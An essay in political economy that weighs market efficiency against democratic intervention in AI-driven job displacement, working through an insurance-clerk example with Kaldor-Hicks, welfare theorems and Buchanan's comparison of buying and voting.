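# Markets, Democracy and Job Displacement: When Values Other Than Efficiency Justify Intervention

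## The argument and the terms it uses

Economists, philosophers and legislators disagree about what a government should do when new technology lets employers do without many of their workers. Some would leave the matter to markets, because they think markets put labour and machines to their most valued use, and would have government at most help the losers afterwards. Others think an elected government may also influence how fast jobs disappear and what happens to the people who held them. In their view, it may do this for the sake of goals that markets don't account for, such as fairness and security, even if the country ends up somewhat poorer.

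An insurance company might employ 400 clerks to check claims and be able to buy software that does the work for less. The public authority can let the company go ahead, delay the change (for instance, by requiring a year's notice), tax the software, or allow the layoffs and compensate the clerks with benefits or retraining.

Governments took up versions of all these options in 2026. In October, China's State Council issued guidelines that call for managing the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries and encourage companies to warn affected employees in advance, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI. In the United States, Representative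 Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill against mass unemployment from AI. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) explains that the bill would put an excise tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction and elder care. A Senate bill would allow 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once the jobless rate reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). Many of the other proposals in Congress would set up training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

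Benefits and training address the results of the firm's decision, whereas a delay changes the decision itself. Voters seem to care about both. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments handle AI and work, cites several pieces of opinion research in which citizens hold views on the pace and terms of technological change as well as on compensation for its losses. Slowing the change may still be unwise, even if citizens want a say over its pace.

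### Terms

A *labour transition* is a period in which technology, trade or policy removes many existing jobs and workers must move to other work or stop working. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, through no fault of the worker, because employers no longer want a person to do the work.

Official statistics define displacement more narrowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. The bureau counted 3.3 million such workers for 2023 to 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent had work again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were outside the labour force. Some had lost their jobs only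 weeks before the survey, so the figures understate how many will eventually find work.

The bureau's count does not list technology as a separate cause. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports a tally of cuts attributed to AI by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Employers cited AI for 142,393 US job cuts, or 21 percent of the total, in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The tally relies on employers' own explanations, and a company may have reasons to blame AI for a cut or to avoid mentioning it. Some states now require companies to disclose AI's role in job cuts.

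*Market allocation* means deciding who gets what through voluntary buying and selling. *Democratic allocation* means deciding this through laws and budgets made by an elected government answerable to citizens, who have equal votes whatever their income. *Efficiency* roughly means getting as much as possible of what people want from the resources available, with each want measured by what the person would pay to satisfy it.

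Every real economy uses more than one form of allocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who distinguished markets from gift and reciprocity, redistribution by a central authority, and production for one's own use. Companies also allocate by hierarchy. At the insurer, a manager rather than a market decides whether clerks or software do the work.

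The two forms also mix in a more basic way, because markets need law. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, lists the political decisions that any market requires: what people can own, how much market power a firm may have, which contracts count, what happens when a debtor cannot pay, and how the state enforces these rules. In *The Free Market Isn't Really Free*, he argues that these decisions "constitute" the free market rather than intrude on it. The philosophers Murphy and Nagel (2002) extend the point to tax in *The Myth of Ownership*. They argue that law creates property rights and that the tax system is part of that law, so a tax does not take something people owned before any law existed. Contract law fixes how much notice the clerks get. Bankruptcy law may decide whether their pensions survive, since, as Reich notes, large American corporations can use it to shed pension obligations.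 "Letting the company go ahead" therefore means applying rules that legislators wrote and could have written differently.

Patrick Carroll of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, replies in *Responding to Reich, Part 2* (2024) that the choice is between a little more market direction and a little more government direction in a given sector, not between markets in general and government in general. Carroll is right, and the clerks raise a question of this kind. Reich's point refutes the idea that any rule about layoffs is an outside intrusion on the market, but it leaves open whether a particular rule, such as a year's notice, is a good one.

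### The argument in four premises

1. Markets respond to willingness to pay, so at best they deliver efficiency.
2. Some things that matter in a labour transition are missing from that measure, or have the wrong weight in it.
3. A democratic government may legitimately pursue those things.
4. Intervention, including control of the pace of change, serves them better than the alternatives do, at an acceptable cost.

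The conclusion is that a government can be justified in intervening even where doing so lowers efficiency.

**Premise 1** rests on how prices work. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up for something, and it depends on how much money the person has. Suppose a clerk costs the insurer $40,000 a year and software does the same work for $15,000. The clerk can keep the job only by offering to work for less than $15,000. Whether she can afford to do so depends on her savings and rent, so one clerk may be able to make the offer while another who cares just as much about staying cannot. *Four functions of markets*, an essay on the blog Interfluidity, makes the general point that need in a market means purchasing power, so under inequality resources go to the richest and may miss those who need them most.

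The premise also includes the words "at best", which imply that markets have no merit besides efficiency. Many defenders of markets deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some appeal to liberty and argue that people have a right to exchange what they own whatever the results. Others appeal to desert and argue that labour markets pay people according to their contribution. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who championed markets, rejected the defence from desert because markets reward the satisfaction of wants, which has nothing to do with moral merit. The defence from liberty is harder to set aside. Even the philosopher Debra Satz, who wants to limit markets, accepts Adam Smith's view that they freed workers from abject dependence on a single lord (*Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, 2023). The argument still works with the weaker premise that prices steer resources by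 willingness to pay. Any freedom that intervention takes away then belongs among the costs in premise 4.

**Premise 2** holds only if a labour transition puts at stake something that matters and that willingness to pay leaves out or weighs wrongly. The clerks' dislike of losing their jobs is not enough by itself, because efficiency already counts it as the amount they would pay to avoid the loss. A fair division of the losses is a better candidate. Satz takes another from Smith, who feared that a life spent on a few simple operations would leave a worker unable to judge public affairs. A labour market shapes the people whose labour it trades, whereas a market in apples doesn't change the apples. On Satz's view, a labour market that stunts workers' capacities as citizens is defective however efficiently it allocates them.

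The legal scholar Richard Posner opposes the argument most directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, he held that legal rules ought to be efficient, meaning they should maximise society's total willingness to pay. If he is right, an unfair division of losses gives a legislator no separate reason to act.

**Premise 3** concerns the state's authority. Friendship matters a great deal, but hardly anyone thinks the state should allocate it, so the premise needs a reason why security or fairness at work is the state's business. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Carroll quotes, thought there was none, because he held that the state's task consists "solely and exclusively" in protecting life, health, liberty and property against violent attack. The economist Donald Boudreaux makes a related objection in a letter that the John Locke Foundation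 (2015) published. He argues that consumers and workers, rather than technology as such, destroy jobs, as when passengers choose Uber over taxis and drivers choose to work for it. In his view, a government that "controls" technology is therefore controlling peaceful choices.

Against this, Nye argues that theories as different as John Rawls's egalitarianism and Robert Nozick's libertarianism commit their followers to political action against the effects of technological displacement. If Nye is right about Nozick, premise 3 holds even on a very restrictive theory of the state. But the measures Nye lists, including a basic income, higher minimum wages and investment in education, raise workers' living standards without slowing automation. Parr (2022) argues from insurance against risk that governments owe displaced workers retraining and new job opportunities as well as benefits. Both arguments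 give a government more authority to help the clerks than to restrict the software.

The word "democratic" matters in this premise too. China's guidelines show that a government can try to manage the pace of automation without having won a competitive election. If they succeed, that would be evidence that such control works, but it would not settle whether the control is legitimate.

**Premise 4** depends most on empirical evidence, because it compares policies. A year's delay might leave the clerks as unprepared as before, or help them less than the same sum in cash, while policyholders pay more for their insurance throughout. The premise faces several objections. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that attempts to suppress technology have generally reduced long-run prosperity, and that policy should aim at adaptation. This is a strong objection to a ban on the software but a much weaker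 one to a year's notice, which is itself a way of adapting. Boudreaux expects interest groups to hijack any democratic control of technology and use it to protect their own privileges. Bennett sets out the arguments for preferring markets to politics, starting with Hayek's argument that markets make better use of knowledge scattered among millions of people. An official choosing the right pace for the insurer would have to know a good deal about both claims software and the circumstances of 400 households.

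The economist Peter Bohm raises a different objection. Elliott (1998), in *Capitalism and the Democratic Economy*, quotes him as saying that even people who care most about just distribution should want maximum efficiency first, because it leaves more to transfer. The British socialist R. H. Tawney, whom Elliott also quotes, thought some lost efficiency would be "cheap at the price" if it led to an industrial system that most workers believed to be fair. Their disagreement depends largely on whether money can compensate the clerks for what they lose, and whether anyone will actually pay it. If both are true, Bohm's case for putting efficiency first is hard to fault.

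### Three claims that people run together

Much of the debate over automation mixes up three claims that need different kinds of support: that markets fail to be efficient, that efficiency is not the only standard for judging them, and that governments do better in practice.

Economists can test the claim of market failure with their own tools. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, model an economy in which displaced workers move slowly to new jobs and can borrow little in the meantime. Firms automate too fast because they ignore the fact that automation cuts these workers' incomes when they cannot borrow. A government in the model would slow automation on efficiency grounds, "even when it does not value equity." *Too fast to adjust* (2026) adds congestion as a second mechanism. Retraining systems have limited room, so each newly displaced worker lengthens the queue for the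 rest. In the model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent when displacement is faster than the retraining system was built to handle. The size of such effects depends on the modellers' assumptions, but where the effects are real, a government can justify slowing the insurer's automation without appealing to fairness.

Whether efficiency is the only standard is an ethical question that no measurement of markets can answer. Satz says her objections "are not primarily problems of 'market failure'", and she uses a market in votes to support this. Even if everyone were fully informed and equally powerful, a citizen who does not care to vote could sell their vote to another who badly wants influence. Both would gain in their own judgment, but the sale would still violate the norm of one person, one vote. A similar test applies to the clerks.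 Suppose they had easy credit and ample places in retraining, so that the market failures were gone, and the insurer's owners still kept the whole gain. Anyone who thinks something would still be wrong holds a value other than efficiency.

The claim that governments do better in practice needs evidence about actual governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing institutions at different levels of abstraction, such as a very imperfect market with an idealised bureaucracy, or a market of fully rational people with corrupt officials. Both sides make this kind of comparison. An advocate of delay may compare today's labour market with a labour ministry that never misjudges an industry, and an opponent may compare a textbook market with a legislature swayed by lobbyists.

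The four-premise argument needs the ethical claim (premise 2) and a version of the practical claim (part of premise 4). It does not depend on market failure. An advocate who cites Beraja and Zorzi has given a reason to slow automation, but no reason to accept a loss of efficiency for the sake of fairness. A critic who shows that lobbyists would capture an automation tax has not challenged the ethical claim. *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020) accuses legal scholarship of confusing such questions. It argues that the scholarship's focus on market efficiency and neutrality made important kinds of power invisible and bred scepticism of democratic politics. That may well explain why many lawyers distrust a public decision about the clerks. Whether the public authority would decide well is a separate question, and answering it requires a record of similar decisions.

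## What efficiency measures and what it leaves out

Premise 1 is that markets deliver efficiency at best. Economists use "efficiency" for two standards, and the insurer's software can meet one while failing the other.

### Pareto efficiency and the Kaldor-Hicks test

A situation is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off, with each person judging their own position. A change is a *Pareto improvement* when at least one person gains and nobody loses. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, credits the idea to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The idea is attractive because, if nobody loses, there is no need to compare one person's loss of satisfaction with another's gain.

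Pareto efficiency does not identify one best outcome. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, points out that an economy has indefinitely many efficient positions, which differ in how they divide wealth. One family could own almost everything in an efficient economy, because any transfer to anyone else would make that family worse off.

It also doesn't help much with actual policies, since nearly all of them hurt someone. Hicks notes that any change in prices benefits people on one side of the market and harms people on the other. Glick and Lozada observe that every lawsuit also has a loser, so legal scholars who wanted to judge rules by their efficiency had to find another test.

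That test came out of a dispute about the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. The encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* recounts how the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the gains outweighed the losses only if everybody affected was treated as in some sense equal. His fellow economist Lionel Robbins thought that assumption unwarranted. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that it was unnecessary, because it was enough that the gainers could have fully compensated the landowners and still come out ahead.

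Hicks adopted the same criterion that year. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if, after it, the gainers could transfer enough to the losers to leave every loser at least as well off as before, and still be better off themselves. The test does not require the transfer to take place. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor's view that whether the landlords should receive anything is "a political question", on which economists have no special authority.

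Economists usually apply the test by adding up money. For each person they estimate *v*, the most that the person could pay after the change without ending up worse off than before. For a loser, *v* is negative and equals the payment she would need. The change passes if

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > 0

Suppose the insurer replaces all 400 clerks with the software and saves $25,000 a year on each, or $10m in total. Competition forces it to pass the saving on to its million customers, and the software lasts six years. Ignoring interest, customers gain $60 each over that time, or $60m in total. Half of the clerks find equally good jobs at once. The other 200 never get back to their old pay and lose $200,000 each over their lifetimes, or $40m in total. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because customers gain $20m more than the clerks lose.

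The change is a Pareto improvement only if someone compensates the clerks. Charging each of the million customers $40 would raise the $40m needed to cover the clerks' losses and still leave every customer $20 better off. Without the charge, each customer gains $60, while the 200 clerks lose $200,000 each on average.

Keeping the clerks is Pareto inefficient in this example, because adopting the software and compensating them would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Adopting the software without compensation may well be Pareto efficient. So a country can move from an inefficient situation to an efficient one and leave 200 people much worse off.

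The result also depends on what the clerks do next. If each of the 200 lost more than $300,000, the software would fail even the Kaldor-Hicks test. Hicks similarly warned that before recommending the closure of redundant firms, an economist should be very sure that the workers and equipment will move to more productive uses.

### What the welfare theorems prove

The case for expecting markets to be efficient rests on two mathematical results. According to the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium of a perfectly competitive economy is Pareto efficient.

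The proof relies on prices. Suppose a loaf of bread costs twice as much as a litre of milk. Shoppers who buy both will adjust their purchases until one more loaf is worth two litres to them. Bakers and dairies will adjust their output until one more loaf uses resources that could have produced two litres. Since everyone faces the same prices, they all end up trading off bread against milk at the same rate, and no further swap or change in production can make one person better off without making another worse off.

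The theorem needs strong assumptions, including that every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices. Blaug lists further exceptions: side effects on third parties, such as pollution; public goods, such as street lighting; economies of scale; and imperfect information. Hicks added the need for foresight. Firms plan on the costs and prices they expect, so an economy can be efficient as planned but turn out inefficient because people guessed wrong. A clerk who trained for a thirty-year career in claims made this kind of guess. Where credit and insurance are missing, the market outcome may suffer from *constrained inefficiency*, meaning that a government could improve on it even under the same limits as everyone else.

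Conversely, under the second theorem, a society can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome through competitive markets if the government first redistributes wealth by *lump-sum transfers*, which are payments and taxes that don't depend on anything people do. This result also requires other assumptions, chiefly that returns diminish as production expands and that people prefer a mix of goods to extremes.

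If the assumptions hold, efficiency and distribution are separate problems. A government that wants the clerks to have more money can transfer wealth to them and let prices determine who works where, without having to preserve their jobs. The claim that governments should redistribute only through taxes and transfers is based on this reasoning.

Real governments don't have lump-sum transfers. A tax on earnings gives people a reason to earn less, and a payment to anyone who loses a job gives a clerk who was about to quit a reason to wait to be laid off. Hicks accepted that almost every kind of compensation affects production. A government that changes the distribution therefore usually gives up some efficiency, and the second theorem doesn't determine how much.

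### Adding dollars that matter differently

In the Kaldor-Hicks sum, a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. *Economic Theory and Environmental Law* (Sagoff, 1981) quotes Posner as saying that the only preferences that count in a system of wealth maximisation are those "backed up by money". Most people think that $1,000 matters more to someone poor than to someone rich, and the clerks' case shows how much difference this can make.

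Suppose each customer has lifetime wealth of $1m and each clerk $500,000, and that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their wealth. This means that equal percentage changes matter equally, so losing a tenth of one's wealth is as bad for a rich person as for a poor one. The totals are then:

- customers: 1,000,000 × ln(1,000,060 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ +60
- clerks: 200 × ln(300,000 ÷ 500,000) ≈ −102

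The software now does more harm than good, by about 42 units. Most of the reversal comes from the clerks' lower wealth. If they had $1m each, like the customers, their loss would be about 45 units and the software would still do more good than harm. The rest arises because the loss falls on a small group. If the same $40m loss were spread over 20,000 people with $500,000 each, each would lose $2,000 and the total would be about 80 units rather than 102.

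Even partial compensation would change the answer again. A charge of about $23 per customer would give each clerk roughly $116,000 and return total welfare to its original level.

Robbins would have objected to the whole calculation. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued that progressive taxes raise total welfare because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Robbins showed that this conclusion depends on comparing different people's satisfactions. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* states that such comparisons involve ethical judgments. Robbins was right, since no measurement establishes that one unit of a clerk's welfare equals one unit of a customer's, and a formula less sensitive to wealth than the logarithm could favor the software.

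But adding up dollars doesn't avoid the problem if the total is supposed to measure welfare. Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone who combines the readings has to weight them, and equal weights are only one possible choice. We can avoid this problem by treating Kaldor's test as a test of economic efficiency, which Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes is the best way to regard it. On that reading, the $20m surplus shows that there is enough money to compensate everyone who loses, but it doesn't settle whether the insurer should install the software if nobody compensates them.

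### The starting point

Efficiency is always relative to what people already own. Elliott states that allocative efficiency means the greatest satisfaction people can get given their existing wealth, and that whether they hold that wealth justly is a separate matter.

Legal rights are part of the starting point and can determine the outcome of the test. The figures so far include only lost earnings. Suppose the clerks also value the work itself, and that a clerk who still has her job would need $350,000 to give it up willingly. If she had already lost it, she would be poorer and could offer less, perhaps $270,000, to get it back. The software is still worth $60m to customers.

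If the clerks have a legal right to their jobs, buying them out costs $70m, so introducing the software fails the test. If the insurer has the right to replace them and has done so, the clerks would pay at most $54m to undo a change worth $60m to customers, so bringing the jobs back also fails. Either way, the existing arrangement stays in place, and an economist who calls it efficient is partly reporting an earlier decision by legislators about notice and dismissal.

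The economist Amartya Sen made a related point in "The Moral Standing of the Market" (1985). Elliott quotes him as calling a specification of the market mechanism "essentially an incomplete specification of a social arrangement." Two countries might have identical labour markets, but the clerks in one own shares in the insurer and have paid off their homes, while the clerks in the other owe next month's rent. Nobody could tell from the efficiency of the market mechanism which country treats its clerks acceptably.

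### Compensation that nobody pays

Hicks acknowledged that efficient reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that Pareto had already argued in 1894 that compensation should matter to policy only if someone actually carries it out.

In *Harming Irreparably*, the economist DeMartino sets out Sen's dilemma about the Kaldor-Hicks test. If the gainers pay the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, it is hard to see how the mere possibility of payment makes the losers any better off, since the 200 clerks don't receive the $40m that customers might have given them.

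Compensating the clerks also has its own costs. If administration and taxes that discourage work waste more than $20m in collecting and delivering the $40m, full compensation uses up the entire gain. Hicks therefore wanted economists to judge each reform together with a definite compensation plan, including the plan's costs. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test. It is much stricter than the standard named after him, and better for deciding about the clerks.

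Even this version assumes that money can make up for every loss. DeMartino traces this assumption to how economists model preferences, where enough of one good can always restore the satisfaction a person loses with another. The assumption is reasonable for most lost wages, but he lists harms that may not fit it, including the loss of one's place in a community, of self-respect and of a valued way of life. If some clerks suffer such harms, their *v* has no finite value and the test cannot produce an answer.

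### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. A change and its reversal can both pass.

In a small example, Adam likes apples twice as much as loaves of bread, so his position scores 2 for each apple and 1 for each loaf. Eve has the opposite preference, so hers scores 1 for each apple and 2 for each loaf. The scores only rank each person's own positions and aren't used to compare Adam's with Eve's. A policy change shifts production from apples to bread and moves wealth from Eve to Adam.

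| Situation | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's score | Eve's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 apples | 10 apples, 6 loaves | 4 | 22 |
| After the change | 6 apples, 8 loaves | 4 loaves | 20 | 8 |
| After, if Adam compensated Eve | 3 apples | 3 apples, 12 loaves | 6 | 27 |
| Change undone, if Eve compensated Adam | 11 apples | 1 apple, 6 loaves | 22 | 13 |

Adam gains enough from the change that he could compensate Eve and leave both better off than before, so the change passes the test. Once it has happened, Eve would gain enough from undoing it that she could compensate Adam and leave both better off than they are now, so undoing it also passes. If the test is used to rank the two situations, each ranks above the other, which Scitovsky called an "absurd result".

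He proposed a double test, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it passes and its reversal fails. Feldman explains that the economist Paul Samuelson was still dissatisfied because the double test can favour one division of a given stock of goods over the old situation and reject another division of the same stock. Samuelson wanted to compare everything people could reach in each situation and call one situation better only if it offers more at every possible distribution, a condition few policies meet.

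The money version of the test is even less reliable. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum of the *v*'s can be positive both for a change and for its reversal, even when the total quantities of goods stay the same. Feldman lists the cases in which adding up money is safe, the simplest being a change that does not affect relative prices.

One insurer's software hardly changes relative prices, so Scitovsky's problem does not undermine the $20m figure in the clerks' example. Automation across a whole economy could change them more, by making office services much cheaper relative to housing or personal care. Even then, a pure improvement in technology avoids the reversal if the calculation includes everything the economy could produce. Better technology adds to what people can make and takes nothing away, so nobody could use the old technology to make everyone better off than in an efficient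 economy with the new one. The problem is more serious for choices between policies that give more of one thing and less of another, such as a tax that makes insurance more expensive and pays for elder care.

### Posner and Dworkin on wealth

Kaldor left the question of compensation to politics, whereas Posner wanted the law itself to maximise wealth. He measured wealth by what people would pay to get something or accept to give it up.

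In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that social wealth isn't valuable in itself. He imagines that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2, and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society's wealth has gone up by $1, but Dworkin thinks society plainly isn't better in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh.

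Posner could reply that wealth matters because it leads to other things, such as happiness. Dworkin changes the story to answer this. Derek is now poor and ill, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. The transfer still raises wealth, but it lowers happiness. The clerks' case works the same way if welfare depends on the logarithm of wealth.

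In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) defended wealth maximisation as an ethically attractive guide to policy, above all in the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Dworkin's examples weaken that position less. Judges who settle contract disputes by asking what raises total wealth may produce good results on the whole, even though wealth isn't what makes the results good. But a rule of thumb needs evidence that it works in the cases where people use it. This one is likely to fail in a mass layoff, in which many people gain slightly and a few poorer people lose heavily.

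### The long-run defence and repeated losers

The best defence of efficiency considers the combined effect of many changes. In 1941 Hicks considered a community that keeps making efficient changes. He admitted that some people might end up worse off than under a different system, but saw "a strong probability that almost all of them would be better off" after enough time. *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2025) quotes the passage and calls the idea Hicksian optimism. The insurer's clerks, for example, buy food, clothes and medicines that are cheap partly because earlier machines displaced other workers.

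This has a good deal of historical support. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, contrasts a society stuck at $3 a day with one that allowed innovation and reached $137. She argues that the gains since 1800 far outweigh the losses of American blacksmiths displaced by cars and Indian bullock drivers displaced by trucks. Adam Smith also valued competition chiefly for growth, which he thought improved the lives of even the poorest. Blaug notes that the concept of efficiency never appears in *The Wealth of Nations*.

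The growth record is separate from the welfare theorems, which concern the best use of resources at a given time. Blaug gives the example of patents, which create temporary monopolies that are inefficient today but that governments accept because they expect more inventions later. No comparable theorem shows that market competition with advancing technology eventually benefits everyone. Xu and Yoshihara tested the idea in a model in which people work for one period and retire in the next, while technology only improves. They proved that competitive markets cannot guarantee that the young and the old will eventually be at least as well off as the first generation was. The proof shows only that someone can end up worse off, although their wording suggests that someone always does. They add that redistribution could fix the problem, since the growing economy has enough for everyone.

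According to DeMartino, Hicks's defence also requires that losses be small compared with the flow of gains and fall more or less at random, so that losing once doesn't make a person more likely to lose again. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky, who worked out a version of the argument in 1972, assumed outright that no loss or series of losses bankrupts anyone.

A clerk who loses $200,000 would have to gain $60 from each of more than 3,300 similar changes to recover the loss. If the losses are random, accepting such changes can still be a good bargain before anyone knows who will lose. Suppose everyone has lifetime wealth of $500,000 and the same chance, about one in 5,000, of being among the losers. The customers' gain is then worth about 120 units of welfare and the clerks' loss is still 102, so the software raises total welfare even on the logarithmic measure.

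Repeated losses undo this. If a clerk who has fallen from $500,000 to $300,000 retrains and loses another $200,000, the second loss reduces the clerk's welfare by more than twice as much as the first. People with the same skills, in the same towns, may well lose again and again, however well the average person does in the long run.

Posner's appeal to consent has a similar problem. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because they accepted the risk. In the same way, Posner argued, people would agree in advance to rules that raise total wealth, since they expect to gain from them overall. This is plausible for people who can't tell whether they will win or lose, but much less so for people who can see that they are likely to lose repeatedly and who, unlike the ticket buyer, never actually accepted the risk.

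Hicks thought that people harmed by inventions had a weaker claim to compensation, because they ought to foresee such risks and allow for them. Mukoyama (2023), in *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion*, models how people could do this. Two groups of equal size each start with 5 units of goods. A policy gives one group 11 units and takes 1 from the other, so without any trading they end up with 16 and 4. If people think the policy very unlikely and can trade claims that pay out if it happens, the group that would gain sells these claims cheaply to the group that would lose. Both then end up with about 10, so the losers are compensated without government action. Mukoyama accepts that this fails for people who cannot protect themselves in advance, such as unemployed workers facing a cut in benefits. An insurance claims clerk is in much the same position unless she can buy a policy that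 pays out if software takes over her work.

The argument from growth requires less than Hicks's or Posner's, because it can admit permanent losers. *Everyone Gains*, an essay on the economics blog Bet On It, praises the Industrial Revolution and free trade but rejects the claim that everyone gains from them, even in the long run. But to justify the losses to the people who bear them, growth has to reach those people while they are alive, through new jobs, cheaper goods or public support. A clerk who loses her job at 58 won't see much of a gain that takes twenty years to arrive. McCloskey herself compares a society that forbids every harmful innovation with one that allows innovation, "perhaps with a social safety net like Norway's." That comparison is a strong reason to let the insurer use the software, but it is no reason against charging each customer $40 to pay the clerks, unless such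 charges would slow growth.

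## How buying and voting differ as ways to allocate resources

The economist Kenneth Arrow began *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) by remarking that a capitalist democracy makes social choices in essentially two ways: by voting, typically for political decisions, and by the market, typically for economic ones. Customers could decide the future of the insurer's clerks by buying the cheapest policy, without thinking about the clerks, or citizens could decide it by voting on a law.

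People have equal votes but unequal incomes. If they expressed the same wishes through buying and voting, this would be the only difference between the two methods, and a government could even out incomes and leave the rest to markets. The case for democratic allocation is stronger if the methods also differ in other ways.

### Buchanan's comparison

*Vote et marché*, a French translation of the economist James Buchanan's article "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market" (1954), compares a person choosing in a competitive market with the same person voting in a direct democracy. Buchanan argued that the slogan "one dollar, one vote", which likens the market to an election with unequal ballots, obscures most of the differences between markets and elections.

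A shopper knows the immediate result of a purchase, because whoever buys the cheaper policy gets it. A voter who supports a year's notice for the clerks can't know whether the law will pass, since that depends on how everyone else votes, so voters may not choose the option they like best.

Voting also gives people a sense of participation in a social decision, and Buchanan expected this to change what they choose. People tend to shop according to their tastes, but are more likely to vote according to their values. Someone might vote to prohibit alcohol and still visit a bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. Even selfish people may vote differently from the way they buy, because a law binds everyone at once. A man who advertises on a billboard, for example, may vote to ban all billboards. A customer who sends $40 to the 200 clerks who lose out gives each of them only 20 cents, but a law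 that charges every customer $40 covers their whole loss. So a customer who refuses to pay alone may still vote for the charge.

The market does better on *responsibility*. Shoppers bear the cost of their own choices, but voters share responsibility with everyone else and can choose not to vote. Buchanan therefore thought that people weigh costs more carefully when they buy. He warned that a vote that looks public-spirited may only show that the voter did not consider the cost. Since one vote in a million hardly ever decides the result, a customer who votes for the $40 charge, whether out of generosity or carelessness, takes almost no personal risk.

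Buying and voting also differ in the alternatives they offer. A household can buy slightly more of one thing and slightly less of another. Insurers can sell policies handled by clerks to people who will pay extra and policies handled by software to the rest. In most votes, people must choose one option or another, and the winning option applies to everyone.

A voter on the losing side has to live under a law they opposed, and Buchanan held that shoppers face no similar *coercion*. Others had objected that social pressure also makes people spend against their will. Buchanan answered by contrasting such pressure with the "direct and unavoidable coercion involved in collective decision" (quoted by the economist Donald Boudreaux, writing as DBx, in *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

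Buchanan's claim is more convincing for shoppers than for clerks. He wrote that people who can no longer sell their skills may feel regret but haven't lost a vote, because they could never have developed those skills if nobody had wanted them. Nobody orders the clerk to do anything, which is a real difference from living under a law, but she has no more control over the result than a citizen on the losing side of a vote, and she may have far more at stake. Buchanan also assumed perfect competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a company may be the only employer in its region, in which case a clerk can't easily take her skills elsewhere.

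Finally, people have equal votes but unequal incomes, so they have unequal *power* in the market. The slogan describes only this difference, and the other five would remain if everyone earned the same. Buchanan saw market inequality as a matter of power rather than freedom because he defined freedom narrowly as the absence of coercion.

He did not say which was better overall. In his view, markets do better at producing consistent individual choices and protecting freedom, while voting may do better at bringing out people's concern for the general interest, and its equal distribution of power may be preferable. He proposed separating the distribution of power from the method of choice. Citizens would first vote on how much to redistribute, then on whether to leave a particular matter to the market. They would have reason to take it out of the market only if the results conflicted with their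 interests or their idea of social welfare badly enough to justify losing some freedom and consistency.

This resembles the second welfare theorem, with power in place of wealth, and has the same practical difficulty. Buchanan conceded that in many real situations nobody can change the distribution of market power separately. If a government can't compensate the clerks, leaving the decision to the market also means accepting whatever bargaining power they have.

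### Wants and judgements

Mark Sagoff's *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* argues against cost-benefit analysis on the grounds that choosing for oneself differs from choosing for a group. Sagoff, a philosopher, describes a conference in Lewiston, New York, where the US government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. Parents there had learned of leukaemia cases among local children. A speaker suggested that residents who knew the scientific facts would choose, in a free market, to live near the site. The residents did not see how their willingness to pay was relevant to their complaint. They wanted to know whether anyone could justify the sacrifice that officials were asking of them.

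Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to achieve what they think is right for the community. These aims can conflict within one person. Sagoff admits that he once had some traffic tickets fixed and then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office.

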